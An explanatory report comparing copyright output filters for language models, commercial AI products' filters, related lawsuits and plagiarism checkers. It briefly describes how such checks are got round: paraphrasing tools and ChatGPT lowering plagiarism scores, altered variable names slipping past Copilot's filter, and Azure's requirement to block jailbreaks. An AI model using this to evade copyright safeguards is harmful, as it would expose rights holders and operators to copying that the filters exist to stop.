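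Filtering damages code more than prose, because one changed variable name can stop a program from working. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* tested MemFree on models deliberately overtrained until they memorized their data. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from about 43 to 32 percent on a set with long solutions, but only from 44 to 41 percent on a set with shorter ones. An automatic fluency score for stories fell from about 2.2 to 1.7 out of 5.

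### How blocking compares with other defenses

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared MemFree with seven other methods in a benchmark called CoTaEval. These included a system prompt with an instruction not to violate copyright, random noise added to the scores of the most likely tokens, and four forms of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular texts from a model's weights.

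The remaining method, R-CAD, searches the protected works for the passage closest to the user's prompt. It then runs the model both with and without that passage, and lowers the score of tokens that the passage makes more likely:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × (score without the passage) − α × (score with the passage)

A larger α pushes the output further from the passage.

The table shows results for a 7B Llama 2 model that the researchers trained further on CNN articles so that it would memorize them. The win rate is the chance that a method reduces copying more than another method chosen at random, across eight measures of similarity. The F1 score measures how well the model could still answer factual questions about the protected articles.

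| Method | Win rate | F1 on protected articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Best unlearning method | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00, after extra training |

No method did well on everything. Unlearning reduced copying the most, but it also removed facts and cut the model's score on a general conversation test from 4.7 to 2.4. R-CAD's F1 score looks perfect only because the questions didn't trigger its search. When the researchers simulated a search that found the right article every time, the F1 score fell to 5.7. MemFree did little better than no defense because most of the eight measures also count near-copies.

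The ranking changed when the researchers put the article in the prompt, as a search-based chatbot would. With the 7B model, the system prompt had a win rate of 59.1 percent and MemFree 45.7 percent. With the 70B model, the system prompt dropped to 28.4 percent and MemFree rose to 62.8 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that the best defense for one model will be the best for another.

### Rewriting until the match is gone

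MemFree can change only the next token; the words before it are already fixed. BloomScrub, from Zhang and colleagues, works on a finished answer and can rearrange whole sentences. The operator sets a maximum number of rewrites and a threshold τ, the length in characters at which a quotation counts as risky.

1. **Generate.** The model writes an answer.
2. **Extract.** A Bloom filter checks every run of 25 characters in the answer, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation. The program joins consecutive hits into one quotation, so k hits in a row give a quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters.
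3. **Compare.** If every quotation is shorter than τ, the user gets the answer.
4. **Rewrite.** Otherwise, the program sends the answer and a list of its quotations to a language model, with instructions to reword them.
5. **Check again.** The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no long quotation is left or it reaches the maximum number of rewrites.
6. **Abstain.** If a long quotation remains, the user gets "Sorry, I am unable to respond."

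The last step, abstention, is optional, but the system needs it to guarantee that no answer contains a verbatim quotation from the reference corpus longer than τ characters. The guarantee holds because a Bloom filter never misses an n-gram it contains. Every 25-character run in a copied passage therefore produces a hit, and the program joins the hits into a quotation at least as long as the passage. False hits can't hide a copied passage, though they can cause an unnecessary rewrite or refusal.

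The guarantee does not cover works outside the corpus, quotations below the threshold, paraphrases or copied plots. The lighthouse sentence with three changed words would pass at τ = 50, since its longest unchanged run is about 45 characters. The guarantee also does not mean that an answer is lawful. Zhang and colleagues describe removing long quotations as a necessary first step that is probably not enough.

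They tested the method on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 CNN articles. For each set, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the articles, then gave it the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the real one. An ordinary copy of the same model did the rewriting. The table shows the longest run of characters that any output copied from the real continuation, and the F1 scores on factual questions.

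| Method | Longest copied run, *Times* | Longest copied run, CNN | F1, *Times* | F1, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 542 | 314 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 44.2 | 27.4 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| BloomScrub without abstention | 54 | 50 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Without a defense, around 20 percent of the outputs contained a quotation of more than 100 characters from the corpus. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.0 percent for the *Times* and 0.1 percent for CNN, even without abstention. Quotations of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9 percent of the *Times* outputs and 5.6 percent of the CNN outputs. Abstention brought all these figures to zero, as the guarantee requires. When the researchers left out the list of quotations in step 4, the share of outputs with quotations of more than 50 characters rose to 16.8 percent for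 the *Times* and 12.1 percent for CNN.

The F1 scores suggest that rewriting doesn't reduce accuracy, but short answers to factual questions rarely contain a long quotation, so the rewriting model probably had little to change. Another language model's ratings of the continuations, out of 5, are a better test. For the CNN articles, the score for agreement with the real article fell from 2.8 to 2.5, and that for avoiding invented details fell from 2.9 to 2.5. The scores for *Times* articles fell less, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Rewriting therefore avoids MemFree's broken words but can still introduce factual errors.

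Some matching text, such as a long proper name, can't be reworded. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long and occurs in the CNN articles. With abstention and a threshold of τ = 50 characters, the system would have to refuse any answer that used the full name. Without abstention, the rewriting model can leave the name unchanged. An operator could avoid these refusals by raising the threshold or keeping a list of permitted names.

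Rewriting is also slow, because each round requires another complete run of a language model, and a lower threshold takes more rounds. The loop starts from a finished draft, so a chatbot can't stream the draft to the user while the checks run.

### Doing without a list of protected works

MemFree, R-CAD and BloomScrub protect only the works an operator has collected. Some newer methods use the models' own behavior to try to detect or prevent copying.

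*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* proposes CP-Fuse, a method that uses two models trained on different sets of copyrighted works. It combines their probabilities for each token and gives less weight to the model that has contributed more to the text so far. If only one model has memorized a novel, the other makes the output less likely to copy it. In tests with models that had memorized stories, math abstracts and code, the long copied passages shrank from more than 1,100 characters to between 25 and 70. CP-Fuse matched the fluency of the original models and solved about as many programming problems.

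Each protected work must occur in only one of the two training sets. This is easy to arrange in an experiment with 3,000 examples per set, but hard with text from the open web, where a famous passage appears in so many places that both models are likely to learn it.

Anchored Decoding, a method from He and colleagues, keeps a large model's output close to that of a small "safe" model trained on openly licensed text. It sets a budget for how far the output can move from the small model's. Steps where the two models agree use little of the budget, which leaves more for later steps.

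The researchers compared the methods at settings that removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying from 16 novels. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported. A language model scored fluency. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the small model and those of all other words from the large one.

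| Method | Accuracy | Fluency (out of 5) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 | – |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 | none |
| R-CAD | 37% | 3.4 | 2.0 times |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 times |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1 times |

Anchored Decoding also had the best combination of accuracy and fluency with the five other pairs of models. MemFree reached the required reduction in copying with only one of the six pairs, and the system prompt never did.

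Two of the comparisons put MemFree and CP-Fuse at a disadvantage. In the biography test, MemFree's list included Wikipedia passages, and an operator who listed only protected works would probably lose less accuracy. CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models, but here one of them was the weak safe model.

Anchored Decoding has a mathematical guarantee too, but it is of a different kind from BloomScrub's. It limits the average divergence between the system's output and the safe model's to a total budget K. From this limit, one can derive a ceiling on the probability of any particular passage:

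p(passage) ≤ (K + 0.7) / L

Here L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the safe model gives the passage. Suppose the passage is 200 tokens long and the budget is 0.5 per token, so K is 100. If the safe model gives each token a probability of 5 percent, L is about 600 and the ceiling is about 17 percent. The guarantee alone would still allow the passage to appear in about one answer out of six. The guarantee also depends on the safe model's training data being free of protected text, and He et al. warn that it does not certify that an output is non-infringing.

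Anchored Decoding doesn't use a list, so it can protect a novel nobody has submitted. However, the operator can't make exceptions. If a publisher licenses its books, an operator with a list can remove them, but the safe model will keep steering the output away from them. Anchored Decoding is also unlikely to stop a chatbot from copying an article in its prompt, because the safe model can read the same article and both models may give its next words a high probability.

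SCOPE, by Zhang, Hu and Wan, works inside a single model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. SCOPE uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert these into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. The researchers ran samples of "copyrighted" and general text through the model and ranked each feature by how often it was more active on the copyrighted sample. During generation, SCOPE sets the top 1,000 features to zero whenever they exceed a threshold.

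On CoTaEval's news articles, SCOPE had an average win rate of 71.7 percent with Google's Gemma 2 model, against 64.5 percent for MemFree. The F1 score on the protected articles fell from 60.9 to 59.4 with SCOPE and to 55.9 with MemFree. Suppressing many more than 1,000 features reduced copying further but began to harm the model's general abilities.

SCOPE needs samples of protected works to find the features, even though it doesn't compare the output with any text. It also needs access to the model's activations and a suitable autoencoder, so outsiders can't add it to a commercial chatbot. The features probably don't represent copyright, because the researchers found that they correspond to things like dialogue between characters and changes in the plot, which also occur in out-of-copyright novels such as Dickens's and in new stories that users ask for.

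A detector could instead look for signs of memorization. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) examined how strongly several models favored the next token at each layer. In the later layers, tokens from memorized passages often had a probability more than 50 percentage points higher than other tokens, and they became highly predictable well before the final layer. A detector that monitored those layers might recognize a memorized passage in time to stop the model before it produced much of the text. It wouldn't need a list of known works, but it couldn't name the work or tell whether anyone owned the copyright.

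## The filters in commercial AI products

Several companies run output filters in products that anyone can buy. They publish useful detail about the filters they offer to programmers and business customers, but much less about the ones in their own chatbots. Most public information about the filters in ChatGPT and Claude comes from lawsuits.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, answers questions in a chat window, and can work alone on longer tasks as a "cloud agent". It has had a filter since June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The first version could block suggestions that matched public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

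The reference corpus is an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub.com. It leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss a function published last week. It can also report a match with a file that its owner has since deleted.

Copilot compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code (roughly a few lines), with this index. Because the surrounding code counts, even a short suggestion could match if it completes a well-known function the programmer has already started.

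A setting, either Allow or Block, determines what Copilot does next. Under Block, it hides any suggestion that matches or nearly matches public code. Under Allow, it shows the suggestion with a reference to the matching code. Individual subscribers choose the setting themselves, while organizations choose it for employees on a company subscription. GitHub notes that some Copilot products have no Block mode, so their users get matching code with a reference whether or not they want to see it.

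A reference gives the address of each matching file and its license, if Copilot found one. In the chat window, a line under the answer links to the matches. When the user accepts a suggestion that appeared during typing, Copilot writes the reference to a log. In some editors the user has to open the log file and search it for "[Public Code References]", so a programmer in a hurry could easily accept matching code without noticing the match. Copilot doesn't check code that the user wrote or suggestions that the user altered. Matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions.

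GitHub recommends testing the feature by asking Copilot for "fizz buzz", a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". GitHub's sample log lists two files that match the result. Copilot could not identify a license for one, and the other is under GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the source code on the same terms. Many programmers have written nearly the same few lines, so the match is very weak evidence that Copilot took them from the GPL file. Copilot reports the license anyway and leaves the user to decide what to do.

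GitHub does not explain how close a "near match" has to be, so it is hard to tell whether the filter would now catch the function with French variable names that got past it in Ippolito and colleagues' experiment.

### Microsoft Azure

Companies use Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to build chatbots and writing tools on OpenAI's models. Microsoft offers them two detectors for what it calls protected material, one for text and one for code. The text detector always checks for four categories, and Microsoft publishes a threshold for each.

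| Category | What counts as copying | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| News | text that is identical or substantially similar to part of an article | more than 200 characters |
| Selected web content | text from webmd.com, a medical information site | more than 200 characters |
| Song lyrics | any part of the lyrics | more than 11 words |
| Recipes | anecdotes, inventive names and creative descriptions | 40 characters or more |

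Under these rules, the detector should flag the lighthouse sentence (25 words, 143 characters) in a song or in the story at the top of a recipe, but not in a news article. The 200-character limit is about 35 words, close to the usual 50-token test for memorization. The limit for lyrics is much stricter, which makes sense for works that may be only 200 or 300 words long.

Microsoft's recipe rules are unusual because they are meant to separate protected from unprotected text. Microsoft accepts lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions, which have little or no copyright protection. It objects to personal stories and to instructions with more description than a cook needs. A program can't make that distinction by counting matching words. Microsoft also treats advice on getting around a paywall as harmful, although such advice copies nothing. It doesn't explain how the software applies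 these rules, so they may describe what Microsoft wants to catch better than how the matching works.

The biggest gap in the list is books, since none of the four categories covers novels or textbooks. Yet Microsoft suggests that a marketing agency could use the detector to avoid publishing "song lyrics or excerpts from books", and that an education company could use it to avoid copying textbooks. Microsoft calls the four categories the major ones, so the index may contain other material, but the company has published no assurance that the detector would recognize Harry Potter.

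Azure's code detector compares output with code from GitHub repositories, but its index stops at April 6, 2023, so it misses anything published in the more than three and a half years since. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses an index for Copilot that is at most several months old. Microsoft gives no minimum length for a code match in Azure's detector.

When used as a separate service, each detector only flags matches, and the customer's software determines what happens next. In the Azure OpenAI service, the customer can choose to annotate matches or filter them out. Either way, Microsoft returns two values showing whether the detector found protected material and whether the system filtered it. For code, the result also includes an example of a public repository that contains the snippet, along with the repository's license.

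#### The link to Microsoft's copyright indemnity

These settings belong to the company that builds the chatbot, not to the people who use it. The company can turn the detectors off, but it then risks losing Microsoft's promise of a legal defense, the Customer Copyright Commitment. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what an Azure OpenAI customer has to do to keep this protection:

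- It must include a system instruction that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement.
- It must test its product for output that reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant continuing problem, and keep a report of the results.
- For writing tools and other open-ended text generation, it must set the text detector to block matches.
- For code generation, it may set the code detector to block or annotate matches. If it only annotates them, it must comply with the cited license for any output that leads to a claim.
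- For both uses, it must block "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim must show that it met these conditions. Microsoft normally gives customers six months to adopt new requirements for existing products. The rule for GitHub's products is shorter. Customers must either set the filter to Block or comply with the licenses the filter cites. Microsoft's own Copilots with fixed safety systems are exempt from the Azure conditions because customers can't change the safeguards.

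The text rule is probably stricter than the code rule because a news article rarely comes with a license that the customer can follow. Under the commitment, a company that switches off the text detector because of false alarms has to pay for its own defense if somebody sues. If the detector is on but misses a copied passage, Microsoft takes on much of the risk.

### Google's Gemini API

Each response that developers receive from Google's Gemini models comes with a short code for why the model stopped. "STOP" means it reached a natural end, and "MAX_TOKENS" means it reached the length limit. "RECITATION" means Google's citation filter stopped the response because of what Google's *Safety and content filters* calls "potential recitation".

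When a filter blocks a response, it deletes the content, so the developer's program receives no text to show the user. The filter gives the model no feedback, so if the program sends the same request again, the model may well produce the blocked passage again. To get a different result, the developer has to change the request, for example by asking for a summary.

Developers can't adjust the recitation check, though Google lets them set thresholds for its filters on hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Those four filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a developer with all of them off can still receive an empty answer because of a suspected quotation.

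The citation filter can also cite source material. Google has described the trigger only as extensive quotation from a web page. It hasn't published how long a match must be to lead to a citation or to stop the answer, or a list of the works the filter checks.

### Amazon's reference tracker

Amazon introduced its reference tracker in 2022 with CodeWhisperer, a coding assistant that it later made part of Amazon Q Developer. The tracker works much like Copilot's code references. When a suggestion resembles open-source code, the assistant shows the programmer the repository's address and license, and logs the reference. Programmers can choose to hide suggestions that have references, and in business accounts an administrator can make that choice for everyone.

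Amazon described the tracker at launch as a check for similarity to particular items in the assistant's training data. That corpus is narrower than Copilot's index of all public repositories. Checking against it suits a search for memorized code, but can't detect a coincidental match with a project newer than the model. Amazon's public descriptions refer to "similar" code without giving a minimum length or a measure of similarity.

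### OpenAI's Bloom filter and browsing limit

OpenAI's Bloom filter holds training sequences prone to regurgitation. The clearest account of it is the brief OpenAI filed on September 4, 2026, in the book authors' lawsuit. According to OpenAI, the filter screens outputs "as they are generated".

The brief doesn't include a match length or the number of sequences in the index. OpenAI also doesn't say what happens after a match, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT refuses, cuts the answer off or switches to another token. OpenAI doesn't describe any setting for users to turn the filter off.

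The description also may not apply to OpenAI's newer models, which the company notes are not at issue in the lawsuit. The case concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI may have changed the filter for later ones. OpenAI calls its safeguards "highly effective" because copied text rarely turned up in samples of ChatGPT conversations, but news organizations suing the company dispute the main sample.

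In a second brief filed the same day in the news organizations' cases, OpenAI describes a different safeguard for answers that draw on freshly fetched web pages. The browsing service selects a limited excerpt from each page, and the model uses these excerpts to write an answer without showing them to the user. According to OpenAI, "the model limits how many words from any single source can appear" in the answer.

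The public version of the brief gives no number for this limit. OpenAI does not mention a separate program that counts the words, which suggests that the model itself applies the limit, through training or an instruction. If so, the limit is probably less dependable than an output filter. A limit per source also allows a long answer that takes a few dozen words from each of several articles.

### Project Giraffe

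OpenAI called its internal work on regurgitation Project Giraffe, and what the company had to disclose about it became the subject of a long dispute. On February 11, 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the project, which the plaintiffs describe as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*).

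The most detailed account comes from news publishers suing OpenAI, including the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and The Intercept. In July 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say the project began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch, and that OpenAI built tools to search its training data for their articles. They say OpenAI then kept the *Times* content that a model was likely to regurgitate and removed content that fell below a likelihood threshold.

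This fits OpenAI's description of how it filled the Bloom filter, so the two sides seem to agree on the basic method. But the public copy of the motion is heavily redacted and doesn't show the threshold or how much of the *Times* went into the filter.

#### What OpenAI's witness could not answer

The plaintiffs tried to get these details in January 2026 by questioning Vinnie Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had worked on the project. Monaco was testifying for the company, so his answers would bind it. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, lists several things that he could not answer, as the plaintiffs reported them:

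- how many evaluations of the filter OpenAI had run
- whether it had run similar evaluations on conversations from its API, the interface that software developers use
- what the filter contained, beyond "the first few sentences of" something that the court has redacted
- whether it contained articles from the *Times* or the other news organizations

The fragment about the first few sentences is the most informative public detail about the filter's contents. If the redacted words refer to articles or books, the filter would be good at stopping a model from reciting a work from the beginning, but much less useful when a user pastes in a paragraph from the middle and asks for the next one. This is only a guess, because the key words are missing.

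Wang watched the video of the deposition and concluded that OpenAI had not prepared Monaco properly. Monaco had spent between two and five hours preparing and had spoken only to his lawyers. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. OpenAI argued that preparation only had to be reasonable and in good faith. Wang accepted that standard but held that a witness can't rely on his own memory if it fails on the most basic questions. She approved another three and a half hours of questioning, which the parties had agreed on, and postponed a decision on sanctions.

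Monaco mentioned that he had reviewed "some metrics related to filter hits", so OpenAI has at least some data on how often the filter finds a match. It has not made those figures public.

#### The logs from before the filter

In March 2026, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of ChatGPT conversations. The order covers "reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs", as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits. News reports and court papers give different totals because the figure of 78 million counts only the larger set.

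Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that ChatGPT generated all 88 million logs before OpenAI introduced the filter. That would make them especially useful as evidence, because they can show how often the model copied text without the filter, whereas logs from a filtered system show only the copying that got through. Comparing the two could give a rough measure of the filter's effect, provided that the models and the users' requests were similar.

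If Bloomberg Law's description is right, ChatGPT must have run for some time without the filter, even though the project started before the launch. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had collected the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed personal information from them. They accuse the company of telling the court for two years that it couldn't efficiently search its data, when it already had tools to do so.

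In the same motion, the plaintiffs quote OpenAI's replies. OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe evaluations were designed to answer "a different", though closely related, question from the plaintiffs'. It also argued that the conversations were unrepresentative and that producing them would be a massive burden. In May 2026, it said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the set of 78 million since April 2025. The plaintiffs replied that this made no sense, given how hard OpenAI had fought the request.

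### Anthropic's guardrails

The main public descriptions of Anthropic's output filter come from two lawsuits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors brought over pirated and scanned books, Judge William Alsup wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had placed additional software between Claude's users and the underlying model to keep infringing output from reaching users. The software filtered both what users typed and what the model produced. Alsup compared it with the limits Google had set on how much of a book people could read through its book search.

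The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work, so Alsup did not have to decide how well the software worked. His opinion doesn't identify the works the software checks for or the length of match it looks for.

Output was a central issue in the other case. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, claiming that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for a court order that would apply while the case continued. The two sides settled the part of that request dealing with output through a formal agreement, called a stipulation, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025.

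Under the stipulation, Anthropic must keep the guardrails it already had, and apply guardrails consistent with them to the input and output of future models. It can change how they work as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still outputs their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain in writing how it will deal with the problem or state clearly in writing that it won't.

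This gives the publishers a way to report a failure and get an answer, which most authors don't have. But the stipulation sets no maximum number of words and no acceptable error rate. It measures future guardrails against those Anthropic had at the time, and the public has no description detailed enough to compare them.

### The systems side by side

In this table, "not public" means that the company's documentation and the court papers described above don't give the information.

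| System | Reference corpus | Length of match | Action | Can it be switched off? | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | all public repositories on GitHub.com, refreshed every few months | suggestion plus surrounding code of about 150 characters | hides the suggestion, or shows it with a source and license | yes, by the user or their organization | how close a near match must be |
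| Azure, text | news, lyrics, recipes and webmd.com | over 200 characters for news and web text, over 11 words for lyrics, 40 characters for recipes | flags or blocks | yes, by the developer, who may lose the indemnity | matching method, and whether it covers books |
| Azure, code | GitHub repositories up to April 6, 2023 | not public | flags with a source and license, or blocks | yes, by the developer, who may lose the indemnity | minimum length and matching method |
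| Gemini API | not public | not public | stops and deletes the answer, or adds a citation | no published setting | corpus and both thresholds |
| Amazon's reference tracker | open-source code in the training data, as described at launch | not public | shows a source and license, or hides the suggestion | the user or an administrator can choose between the two actions | measure of similarity |
| OpenAI's Bloom filter | training sequences prone to regurgitation | not public | screens output during generation, but the response to a match is not public | no published setting | size and contents of the index, and use with newer models |
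| ChatGPT's browsing limit | the web pages fetched for the answer | a maximum number of words per source, not public | limits the words taken from each source | no published setting | the number, and how the system enforces it |
| Anthropic's guardrails | not public | not public | filters input and output | no published setting | nearly all technical details |

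## Plagiarism checkers and AI-generated text

Ordinary plagiarism checkers can also be used to check AI-generated text for copying. Schools and universities use Turnitin, and the same company sells iThenticate to publishers. Copyleaks serves both schools and businesses, while Copyscape is for website owners checking whether other sites have copied their pages. The user submits a text and gets a report that highlights matching passages and usually gives a similarity score as a percentage.

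Most plagiarism checkers are older than ChatGPT and were designed to check human writing. They look for text that an author may have taken without credit, while a copyright check also has to catch copying that credits its source.

### From submission to report

The companies don't publish their full matching methods, but a check generally has five steps:

1. **Text extraction.** The software extracts the plain text from a Word file or PDF. It can miss words that the file doesn't store as ordinary text. Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, describe writers who paste a passage in as an image, or replace letters with look-alikes from another alphabet.
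2. **Candidate search.** The software looks for documents that probably share passages with the text. A service with its own database can look up fingerprints, for example with winnowing. Others send phrases to a search engine. Copyscape relies on Google, and several smaller services used Microsoft's Bing when Foltýnek and colleagues tested them.
3. **Detailed alignment.** The software compares the text with each candidate and marks the runs they share. If several sources contain the same passage, the report lists the best match first and the others under it.
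4. **Exclusions.** The user can remove quotations, the bibliography and short matches from the report. In iThenticate, the lowest cutoff for short matches is eight words. Users can also leave out whole sections, such as the abstract or the methods, which the program recognizes by their headings, according to iThenticate's *Using filters and exclusion settings in the classic report*.
5. **Scoring.** The software calculates the similarity score from the matches that remain.

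Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report* gives the formula that iThenticate uses:

similarity score = (matching words) / (total words in the document)

Crossref is a membership organization for scholarly publishers, many of which use iThenticate through it.

A plagiarism checker's setting for excluding quotations makes sense for a student essay, because a quotation with a proper source isn't plagiarism. In a copyright check, the same setting can hide copied text. If a chatbot reproduces a chapter of a novel inside quotation marks, the setting could remove the whole chapter from the report.

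Turnitin tells students that it "does not check for plagiarism". It highlights similar text, and a teacher has to decide what the similarity means.

### Two texts that both score 15 percent

Suppose two chatbots each write a 1,000-word article. The first article contains 15 stock phrases of ten words each, such as "as a result of the changes that took place in", and each phrase matches a different web page. The second contains one 150-word passage from a recent novel. Everything else in both articles is original.

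| | Stock phrases | Copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 150 | 150 |
| Similarity score | 15% | 15% |
| Longest match | 10 words | 150 words |
| Highest score for a single source | 1% | 15% |
| Score without matches under 12 words | 0% | 15% |

The similarity score is the same, although only the second chatbot has copied anything a publisher would worry about. The score also depends on the length of the document. The same 150 words make up 50 percent of a 300-word answer, 3 percent of a 5,000-word report and 0.15 percent of a 100,000-word book. Turnitin rounds its scores, so it would show 0 percent for the book.

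Some researchers nevertheless treat 15 percent as a limit. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* compares AI-written and human-written abstracts about spine surgery, and describes 15 percent as a commonly recognized standard for plagiarism. The ChatGPT abstracts averaged 20.7 percent, and those from Bard, an early Google chatbot, averaged 32.1 percent. Medical abstracts share a lot of standard wording, so these averages don't show whether the chatbots copied passages or just used phrases common in the field.

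Turnitin does not define an acceptable score. In one of its examples, a student who pasted in a chunk of a website scores 20 percent, and one who quoted several sources correctly scores 22 percent. In another, Eric hands in a paper by his classmate Jane and scores 25 percent. Jane hands in the same paper a few days later and scores 100 percent, because Eric's copy is now in the database.

The score for each source is more useful. The publisher Springer Nature advises editors to check it, and considers individual scores of 1 to 5 percent generally no sign of plagiarism. That advice works well for the two articles in the table, but it would miss an article with 40 words from each of five newspapers, since no single source would exceed 4 percent. StrikePlagiarism.com, a Polish service, reports one score for small fragments and another for longer passages (Reposo, 2025, *StrikePlagiarism.com*).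 The article with the stock phrases should score much lower on longer passages than the one with the copied passage.

### What the databases contain

Plagiarism checkers search very large collections, but mostly of the kinds of text that students and researchers copy.

| Material | How a service gets it | Value for a copyright check |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | its own crawler, or a search engine | finds articles, lyrics and book extracts on open pages, but may name a site that copied them |
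| Journals and academic books | publishers supply the text | good for scholarly work, of little use for novels |
| Student papers | schools and students submit them | very low |
| The customer's own documents | the customer uploads them | good for a publisher that adds its own books |

iThenticate advertises 82 million academic articles, books and conference proceedings. Much of this text comes from publishers in return for cheaper checks. Crossref's *Similarity Check* describes the arrangement: a publisher can join once at least 90 percent of its journal articles have links to the full text, which Turnitin then adds to its database. Every new member therefore makes the checks better for the others. Book publishers could set up a similar exchange for novels, and the result would be one of the reference corpora that a copyright filter needs.

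Turnitin's archive of student papers contained 1.9 billion submissions by June 2025. The archive is useful to a teacher who suspects that two students have shared an essay, but it could be misleading in a copyright check, because a sentence from *Beloved* might match a student's essay about the novel.

These companies don't advertise any collection of current fiction, paywalled news or song lyrics. Extracts from such works appear on open web pages, but a service may not find them. In the tests by Foltýnek and colleagues, only one of 15 services found a Czech thesis on a university's public website, and none found a Slovak article in an open-access journal.

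### Independent tests

Foltýnek and colleagues ran their tests in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. They contacted 63 companies, 20 of which agreed to take part, and the final tests covered 15 services. They prepared documents in eight languages from Wikipedia, open-access papers, student theses and online articles. Most came in three versions: copied exactly, with words replaced by synonyms, and paraphrased by hand. The test set also included translations.

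The researchers ignored the similarity scores, which they thought could be misleading. Two or three of them read each report and scored it from 0 (the service found one sentence or less) to 5 (it found all or almost all of the copying). The table shows the average scores for three services. Urkund was a Swedish service.

| | Turnitin | Urkund | Copyscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, exact copy | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
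| Wikipedia, synonyms | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Wikipedia, paraphrase | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| All sources, exact copy | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All sources, synonyms | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| All sources, paraphrase | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Translation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

All three services found nearly everything copied word for word from Wikipedia, so their matching works well on exact copies. Their scores for exact copies across all sources were much lower, probably because many of the other sources weren't in their databases. Scores also varied by language, with Turnitin averaging 3.7 across all types of copying in English but 1.2 in Latvian.

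The researchers left out documents with restricted access after one company complained that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage. This made the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how well any service finds paywalled news or commercial books. Several of the researchers help organize conferences that receive money from Turnitin, Urkund and two other companies in the test.

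Plagiarism Today's *Comparing the Top Plagiarism Detection Tools* points out that no service earned the top grade, "useful", for the amount of copying it found. Turnitin, Urkund and the German service PlagScan were graded "partially useful". Urkund and PlagScan have since merged, and Turnitin bought the merged company in 2021.

#### Text rewritten by machines

Later tests have concentrated on automatic paraphrasing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) includes a test with SpinBot and SpinnerChief, two programs that disguise a text by replacing words. Turnitin reported a 100 percent match for almost all the unaltered Wikipedia texts. The average match fell to 74 percent when SpinnerChief changed a few words, 50 percent when it changed more, and 31 percent when SpinBot rewrote the text. PlagScan's averages for the same three kinds of rewriting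 were 19, 3 and 1 percent.

Early chatbots were not much better at hiding a source. In *The Ability of ChatGPT in Paraphrasing Texts and Reducing Plagiarism*, 90 paraphrases by ChatGPT averaged a score of 45 percent in iThenticate. Asking it to "reduce the plagiarism" lowered the average only to 44 percent.

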